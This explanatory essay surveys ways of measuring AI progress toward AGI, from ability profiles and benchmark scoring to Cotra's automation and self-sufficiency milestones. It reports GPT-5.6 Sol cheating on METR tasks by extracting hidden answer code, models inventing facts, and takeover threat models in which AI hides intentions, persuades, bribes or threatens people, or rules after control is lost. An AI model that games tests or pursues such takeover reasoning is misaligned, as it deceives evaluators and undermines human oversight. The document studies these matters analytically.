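A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real work, and one above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings. Measuring systems this way is still only a plan, since the profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are of invented systems. Good tests are scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, so Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for them.

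The lists differ most in how much weight they give stored knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues give 30 of their 100 points to general knowledge, literacy and mathematics. Planning gets one point, and the sample question is to plan a 14-day trip to three European cities. DeepMind treats factual knowledge as part of memory and includes planning in executive functions. It measures speed separately because speed depends partly on hardware.

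Neither list covers physical skill in much detail. The full theory of human abilities has 16 broad abilities, including touch, smell and bodily coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out because they wanted to measure mental ability rather than sensors and motors. DeepMind includes motor control as one type of output but doesn't cover touch or smell in detail.

Both lists also leave out how independently a system works in use. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to measure this separately, through factors such as tool use, coordination with others and economic output. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a system's tendencies matter too, such as its willingness to take risks. A system that could do all of an accountant's calculations would still be unfit for the job if it sometimes invented receipts.

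### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

Suppose a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, is 82. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 72. The harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is 50. If 80 were enough for general intelligence, the system would qualify under the arithmetic mean but not under the other two.

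All three are cases of one formula for n scores, s₁ to sₙ:

mean = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

This is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the less strong scores compensate for weak ones. Raising the weakest score in the example from 10 to 20 adds one point to the arithmetic mean but almost 17 to the harmonic mean.

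In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fourati argues that no single p is right and averages the result over all values from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then scores 24 and GPT-4 scores 7, compared with arithmetic means of 58 and 27. (The 58 comes from the first version of the Hendrycks scores.)

GPT-5's score of 24 depends heavily on its zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Replacing it with a thousandth would have given about 31. Fourati also considers a system like GPT-5 with a memory score of 30. Using the published scores, that system would have an arithmetic mean of 60, a geometric mean of 54 and a harmonic mean of 49. The three means are close once the zero is gone, so most of the dispute about GPT-5's overall score is over how much a complete lack of memory storage matters.

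This formula has the same form as the one for output in a weak-link economy, with σ equal to 1/(1 − p). The arithmetic mean assumes that abilities are perfect substitutes, and the harmonic mean assumes a σ of 0.5. If σ were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for tasks, the system with nine scores of 90 would get 26. Fourati chose the range of p as a reasonable middle ground, without evidence about how well one ability makes up for another in real work.

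The other objection is to weighting every ability equally. In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), Reynolds points out that a slow system can still learn and reason, while a system that retains nothing can't build on experience, yet both lose the same 10 points. He would give more weight to abilities that are closely tied to general intelligence in people or that other abilities depend on.

Reynolds's example weights don't solve the problem. They give reasoning 14% and memory storage 7%, less than it would get under equal weighting. They raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64, even though it still remembers nothing. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and would replace them after experiments that weaken one ability at a time and measure what else gets worse. His proposal to retest systems after a delay is more useful, because an employer needs to know if a system that scores 70% on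 reasoning today will score 30% tomorrow.

### Lasting memory and learning on the job

A new employee becomes more valuable over months by learning which clients pay late and which spreadsheet has errors. A system with no lasting memory can't build up this kind of knowledge, which would seriously impair work that depends on long relationships or on knowing an organisation, such as psychotherapy or managing a large account. Lasting memory matters much less for translating a contract, since almost everything the translator needs is on the page.

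Burnell and colleagues separate learning (acquiring knowledge and skills) from memory (retaining them), because a system could keep a perfect record of its mistakes and still repeat them. Lack of learning matters most in jobs that people master through practice and that nobody has documented well.

Developers usually work around a model's poor memory by putting everything relevant into the context window, the text that the model can consider at once, or by letting the system search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions" and say that long contexts are expensive, can overload a model's attention and fail when a task involves weeks of accumulated material. They suggest an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience, which would address learning as well as memory.

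Reynolds objects that a model with a long context forgets everything when someone disables the context. This is a good reason to deny that the model itself has learned anything. But an employer has no reason to disable the context, and people rely on diaries and filing cabinets too. The economic effects depend more on whether a long context is good and cheap enough for the job than on whether the model itself has learned.

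A set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3 shows how much such a workaround can achieve. The games have no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal for themselves. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026. The score for each level, which can't exceed 1, is

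(human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. An AI system that takes 100 actions where that person took 10 scores 1%.

By July, Anthropic's Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports. OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two different settings. One kept the model's reasoning from earlier moves, which the official test discarded, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%, almost five times the official one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls the gain a tripling, so the two scores may not be directly comparable. The model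 was the same in both cases, so much of what looked like weak reasoning was due to the loss of earlier information.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a standard set-up that lets a model select which notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own way of managing earlier context, as Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports. The standard set-up gives every model the same help, so the lower score is better for comparing companies. That score doesn't necessarily mean that Astra failed a third of the games, because a system that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the human player would also score about 63%.

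A score doesn't measure general ability if the system had help designed for that particular test. Using a set-up that researchers built by hand, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects anything made for the test. The same distinction applies to jobs. A memory aid that works in any office makes the product more capable, but one that engineers have to rebuild for each task makes it more expensive to adopt.

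Even a nearly perfect score is evidence only about a particular kind of puzzle. On a private test of similar games, Opus 5 showed a much smaller improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

### Planning over long tasks

Building a bridge or bringing a drug to market takes years, and early decisions limit later ones. A system that loses track of its goal after a day can do parts of this work but can't run the project. People can compensate by dividing the project into short tasks, checking each result and managing the overall plan themselves. This works badly when a discovery in one task changes what the others should be, as often happens in research.

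The best-known measure of progress here is METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

The latest figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few for it to fail. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview later reached about 16 hours, at the upper edge of what the tests could measure. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, was published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains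 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

AI with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day and a half of any job, because the test tasks, as Lee notes, are self-contained and easy to check, whereas real projects involve other people and have goals that change along the way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentator's analysis of company data, finds that the length of tasks AI completes reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. These data are closer to ordinary work than METR's tests are, but they cover only a few months at one company.

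### Reliability

A system that succeeds half the time can be very valuable for finding mathematical proofs, because ordinary software can reject the wrong ones, but it would be useless for running a payroll. METR therefore also reports a horizon for 80% success, which is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that in METR's first measurement of GPT-5, the horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

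Suppose a system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If it completes 12-hour tasks half the time, it completes tasks of just under 4 hours 80% of the time, and only tasks of about 10 minutes 99% of the time. GPT-5's horizon fell even faster than this when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%. Many jobs require a success rate above 99%, so a system with a long 50% horizon can still need supervision.

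If results are easy to check, a system that often fails can try again. Seven independent attempts at a task with a 50% success rate produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. The extra attempts don't help if nobody can tell which one succeeded. Attempts by copies of one model also may not be independent, because the copies may make the same mistake every time.

Metacognition would let a system detect when it was probably wrong, so it could pass the difficult cases to a person and handle the rest alone. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests testing whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy and whether it declines to answer when it should. GPT-5 got none of the four points that Hendrycks and colleagues award for not inventing facts. Letting it search for information reduces such errors, but it can still misread what it finds.

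Some failures don't come from a lack of ability. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so METR couldn't give a single reliable figure, and an employer would have the same difficulty judging the model's work.

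### Judgement about what to do

Managers, scientists and civil servants spend much of their time judging which problem to work on and when a result is good enough. A system that can do only well-specified tasks could assist them but not replace them. Developers find this judgement hard to train. They reward models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result immediately, but it may take years to discover whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

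METR's November update included tests of judgement. Models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of judgement, both chosen for their relevance to AI research, but the results fit the view that AI improves fastest where success is easy to check.

An earlier METR experiment measured how well AI uses a budget. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six AI models each got up to $10,000 to speed up an already optimised version. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped it up by about 1% and 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% gain.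 AI was better value only on budgets up to about $3,300, because its returns fell faster than people's as spending rose. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable, though many weren't very original.

People can work around a system's poor judgement by setting its goals themselves. One person might then direct a hundred systems, which would enormously change how firms work, but the number of good decisions that person could make would limit what the systems achieved. Alternatively, people can replace a vague aim with a number for the system to maximise, but the system may raise the number without doing what anyone wanted, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows.

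### Whether tests of human abilities predict impact

Intelligence tests work for people partly because human abilities are correlated. Someone who can do calculus can almost always remember a conversation from yesterday, so nobody has to test for it. GPT-5 could do calculus but could not remember yesterday's conversation. A test that predicts people's job performance may therefore predict a machine's much less well, because the machine may lack untested abilities that people with the same score usually have.

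A very low score can also be misleading. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, yet the time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 3 hours for GPT-5. Better reasoning and longer contexts were evidently enough for software tasks of that length, though they may not be enough for a year-long project. AI clearly doesn't need humanlike long-term memory for every task that such memory helps people do.

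Hendrycks and colleagues want to exclude such substitutes because they ask whether a machine has the abilities that people have. Burnell and colleagues test what a system can accomplish by any method, and would include its built-in tools as long as the people in the comparison get the same ones. Their approach is better suited to predicting economic effects. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system wants correct diagnoses, whether the system recalls the disease or looks it up.

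Machines also have advantages that a test based on people could miss. They can take in text without seeing it, and some measure distance with lasers. In the persuasion experiments, AI's lead over expert debaters seemed to come mostly from writing much more and much faster, so a test of social understanding might have shown nothing remarkable.

Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work. They expect that a system that can't plan will fail at long projects, and that one with poor social understanding will fail in complicated dealings with people. Both predictions are plausible, but testing them would require comparing the profiles of many systems with their results in real jobs, and nobody has yet published a profile of any system using DeepMind's framework.

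## How to decide which capabilities matter for a given outcome

A profile of mental abilities can show what a system lacks, but not whether the gap matters. A system with poor social understanding might fail as a manager and still design excellent computer chips. To find out which abilities matter, we can choose an outcome and work back to what it requires:

1. Define the outcome clearly enough that people could agree on whether it had happened.
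2. List the work it requires, including physical work, checking and getting permission.
3. For each piece of work, ask how much would still get done without people.
4. Look for substitutes for the abilities the system lacks, such as hired people, better tools or many copies working at once.
5. Find the piece of work that still limits the outcome.
6. Ask whether the system could use the abilities it has to gain the missing one, and how long that would take.

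Suppose a city wants its buses to run without staff, so AI has to both drive and repair them. A system that could only drive would keep the buses running until they broke down. The city could replace broken buses with new ones, but this would soon become too expensive. The lack of repairs would then limit the service, and better driving wouldn't help. A system that was also good at engineering might eventually redesign the buses so that simple robots could repair them.

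In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, worked backward from human extinction to what AI would need to cause it. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, he concluded that AI could succeed only if it had extinction as a goal, controlled the means to cause it, stayed hidden while persuading people to help, and kept operating after society collapsed.

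Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI system would not need to act quickly, because people who lost control of it would probably never regain it. Such a system would have little reason to hide, so secrecy is necessary only while people can still stop it. A list of required capabilities can be wrong if it leaves out an assumption like this.

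### What would happen without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposes measuring how much a sector still needs people by how far its output would fall if nobody could do the work people now do in it. She describes this measure in *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100%. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but they would fall to zero without people, because nobody would run the machines.

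Let B be a sector's output when people and AI work together, P its output with people alone, and M its output with AI and other machines alone. Cotra's three milestones are then

adequacy: M > 0

parity: M > P

supremacy: M > B

Suppose a company makes 100 units of research progress a year with both people and AI, and would make 20 with people alone. AI reaches adequacy when it can make any progress by itself, parity when it can make more than 20 units, and supremacy when it can make more than 100. At supremacy, adding people reduces progress. This is already true in chess, where a computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner. Parity is a much weaker condition than it sounds, because a company that had just reached it would still lose almost 80% of its progress if it lost its staff.

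Adequacy would be easy to miss, because no company would give up nearly all its progress to test whether AI agents could do AI research alone. Cotra thought the agents of early 2026 would get stuck within weeks if they had to, but she wasn't certain, since tens of thousands of them might make a little progress over several years.

She expects two sectors, AI research and AI production, to set the pace for the rest of the economy. AI production includes chips, the factories and equipment that make them, and the power plants that run them. Applying the three thresholds to each sector gives six milestones.

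Cotra expected AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She expected the last step to be fast because at parity AI companies would have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. She thinks the resulting systems could learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips, from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

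The most important assumption in Cotra's sequence is that skill at AI research eventually produces every other skill that AI needs. She has doubts about this assumption. Wiblin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, reports her concern that AI might become very good at AI research but stay bad at everything else, including research on making AI safe.

### How far apart the milestones are

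In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE (software engineering) tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt uses Cotra's idea of parity. He compares removing the people with going back to the AI of 2020. His production milestone is broader than hers because it includes everything needed to win a war, from weapons research to logistics. The table shows their median dates.

| | Cotra | Greenblatt |
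|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 | Late 2034 (including war) |

Cotra's median date for production parity is about two and a half years after her median date for research parity, and Greenblatt's is nearly four years after his. But Greenblatt explains that the difference between two median dates exaggerates the typical delay. Suppose research parity has a 60% chance of arriving in two years and otherwise arrives in five, and production parity has a 60% chance of following one year later and otherwise follows four years later. The median delay is one year. However, there is only a 36% chance that both steps go quickly, so the median date for production parity is six years away, four years after the median date for research parity.

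The effect is large in Greenblatt's forecasts. His median dates for research parity and for AI that dominates top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a delay of only about 1.75 years if research parity arrives before 2035. He warns that his estimates change a lot when he thinks about them more.

In the discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt explains that either AI that dominates top experts or his production milestone could come first. Automated industry needs huge numbers of robots, but the AI that runs them could be well within the human range on key skills. If AI improves slowly, there may be time to build the robots before AI surpasses the top experts. If Greenblatt is right, AI could take over most of the work of industry and war without surpassing people in nearly all cognitive domains.

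### AI that could survive without people

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a more demanding milestone in Planned Obsolescence. It would consist of AI systems and the chips, robots and factories they depend on. Together, these could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

The systems would first have to keep their computers running, which means maintaining power plants, electrical equipment and buildings. More efficient software would let them run more copies on the same chips, but only up to a point. After that, they would need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power plants. As they grew, they would have to replace materials that ran short, cope with pollution from their own industry and prepare for dangers such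 as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science and technology far beyond what people have now.

She prefers this milestone to definitions based on "virtually all cognitive tasks" because people interpret those words very differently. One person might think current AI already qualifies, while another imagines something that could run the world. Almost nobody who says we already have AGI would say today's AI could survive without us. Describing the consequence in detail makes it easier to see where people disagree.

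The two milestones also require different abilities. A self-sufficient population wouldn't need to write good novels or comfort a grieving customer, because it would have no readers or customers. A system could do both better than anyone and still stop working when its power supply failed.

Self-sufficiency also depends on where people have put AI to work. A system might be able to run power plants, but if people had always run them, it might not get robots into them in time to take over. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage because it brings out real disagreements about the future. She expects AI companies and chip factories to automate their own work as soon as they can, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years.

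### The dispute over robots and chip factories

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree by decades about when self-sufficient AI will arrive. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

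Cotra suspects that software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, as she thinks it did with driverless cars. If so, better AI could make robots useful quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an object firmly enough to lift it without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would cost too much to keep repairing.

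His example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype that works as well as a person to the 100 million or billion robots needed to replace people.

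Production figures give some support to both. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. Output was doubling every six months, but from such a small base that the trend may not last. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb.

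Making ten million robots a year would be enough for a fleet of 100 million if each robot lasted ten years, but the fleet would never exceed 10 million if each lasted only a year, so Lee is right to emphasise durability. But if robots were durable and output doubled every year from 10 million, factories would have made 100 million within four years. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary human engineers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots. Their estimates could be much too low if AI surpassed top engineers.

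Lee also worries that nobody has written down much of what chip workers know. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings stop a specific machine from failing. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this work because automating it would be profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

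Lee doubts the profits would be so large. Automating a chip factory would save thousands of workers' salaries, but it might not make the factory run much faster, and he expects most routine tasks there are already automated. Cotra thinks the main gain would be more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can easily supply, and a shortage of trained workers makes it harder to build factories elsewhere. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he isn't sure automation would make them easier to build if the shortage is of expertise that is hard to pass on.

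Cotra's argument about profit is convincing for chip factories, where one improvement could be worth billions of dollars, but less so for the thousands of small suppliers they depend on, such as a mine where a person does only the last 1% of the work. Lee expects people to keep many such jobs, because pairing a simple robot with a person is often cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned to write essays and computer programs together.

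Lee and Cotra largely agree on what evidence would settle the matter. Both would watch how many humanoids companies make and how well the robots work, and Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. Cotra would also like someone to map the whole AI production process and count the people it still needs. She guesses that it currently needs tens of millions.

### Substitutes for missing abilities

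AI without robots could still get physical work done by hiring people. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI-directed human labour to come before fully autonomous robot factories. A worker with a camera and an earpiece could do an unfamiliar repair without years of training while an AI system explained each step. A comment on the paper relays David Manheim's objection that the gains from AI direction could be much larger than the paper estimates. If the best workers are many times better than the average, good instructions could raise output enormously.

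Cotra and Lee both think AI could run a society this way well before robots could replace everyone, but they disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough to help millions of robots, while Lee expects tens of millions, because someone has to be at every remote mine and broken cable. The number matters for an AI takeover because a system that needed only a few hundred people could bribe or threaten them, while one that needed tens of millions would depend on the cooperation of much of society.

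Repeated attempts can also substitute for good judgement when results are easy to check. Greenblatt had AI agents work on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents wrote their own tests and kept changing the program until it did better on them, so most mistakes did little harm. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that depended more on finding good ideas, they made progress worth a few days to a little over a week of work. Judgement is therefore much less important for copying existing software than for research, even though both involve writing code.

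Sometimes people can redesign a task so that it requires less of a particular ability. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. If we listed the essential abilities based on how people work today, we would include dexterity and overlook this option.

### Three hypothetical systems

The following comparison is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses three invented systems:

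- The remote expert is better than top experts at every task a person can do through a computer, but it has no robots.
- The AI researcher is superhuman at AI research and poor at everything else.
- The average worker matches a typical person at every job, including physical jobs, which it does with robots. It costs far less than a salary and can learn.

| | Explosive growth | Faster AI progress | Mass-casualty misuse | Self-sufficiency |
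|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote expert | Only once it has robots | Yes | Yes, with human help | No |
| AI researcher | Only by building broader AI | Yes | Not directly | No |
| Average worker | Yes | Somewhat | Little | Yes, if already in use everywhere |

Only the remote expert surpasses people in nearly all cognitive domains, but the average worker does better on growth and self-sufficiency.

The average worker could cause explosive growth because companies could build as many as they could afford, and physical work would no longer limit the economy. This assumes that it could learn to design chips or run a laboratory as well as the people who do so now. If it couldn't, those jobs would limit growth. With the remote expert, physical work would limit growth until someone built robots. Robots would be unnecessary only if remote work were a good substitute for physical work, as Barnett assumes.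 The AI researcher makes nothing that most of the economy buys, so it would first have to create a system with broader abilities. If its discoveries improved only AI research, growth would hardly change.

The remote expert and the AI researcher would both speed up AI progress, since people already do almost all of this research on computers, unless computing power for experiments were the limit. Sustaining the acceleration would be harder, since that also depends on how much progress each doubling of research yields. The average worker would help less because it would have only average judgement about which experiments to run. But Greenblatt thinks that much of today's progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed it up a lot. If the average worker could learn to be such an engineer, it could also contribute a lot.

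For misuse, we assume that a person supplies the goal. The remote expert could give a small group expertise its members lacked, and they could do the physical work themselves. The system would be much less dangerous if the group couldn't get the materials or master the practical skills, or if the developer's safeguards worked. The AI researcher couldn't help with biology or chemistry. However, AI research involves a lot of programming, so in practice the system might also be good at hacking, which would make it directly dangerous. The average worker would provide extra labour rather than rare knowledge. This would matter most to a group that already had an expert but lacked staff, or to any group if the system could learn to be an expert.

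If everyone died, the remote expert would know how to run a power plant but have no way of doing it. It could survive only if enough robots already existed for it to take over. The AI researcher would need robots and a successor that knew how to use them, and it would have to create both before people died. The average worker could keep itself going if it already did the work in mines, power plants and chip factories, but it would fail if people had kept even a few essential jobs to themselves and never taught it how to do them.

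### Where working backwards goes wrong

Nobody knows in advance every way to reach an outcome. Greenblatt imagines AI that could do easily checked software tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but was no better than current AI at anything else. He thinks it would speed up AI research enormously, probably by a very different route from the one that drives progress now, such as finding improvements through small experiments. A list of what AI researchers do today would miss this possibility. Cotra likewise thinks self-sufficient AI might come from tiny machines that copy themselves using biological methods, and so might not need humanoid robots.

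A list can also omit work that the outcome requires. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, the test of professional tasks, while AI's economic effects stayed small. Employers evidently needed more than the tasks on the list. Omitting a requirement makes an outcome look closer than it is, which is the opposite of the effect of overlooking a substitute.

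Substitutes for a capability are especially hard to foresee when people can imagine only the human way of doing a task. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes how people repeatedly propose tests that seem to require intelligence because nobody can think of a mechanical way to pass them. Chess was one such test, and computers passed it by searching through possible moves. Before then, someone working back from the goal of beating the world champion might have concluded that a machine would need human intuition.

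The capabilities AI would need can also depend on which outcome is chosen. Cotra chose self-sufficiency partly because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would soon stop working. AI would need robots or some replacement for them to survive after human extinction, but it may not need them just to take control, because Cotra thinks AI could plausibly rule while people still did the physical work.
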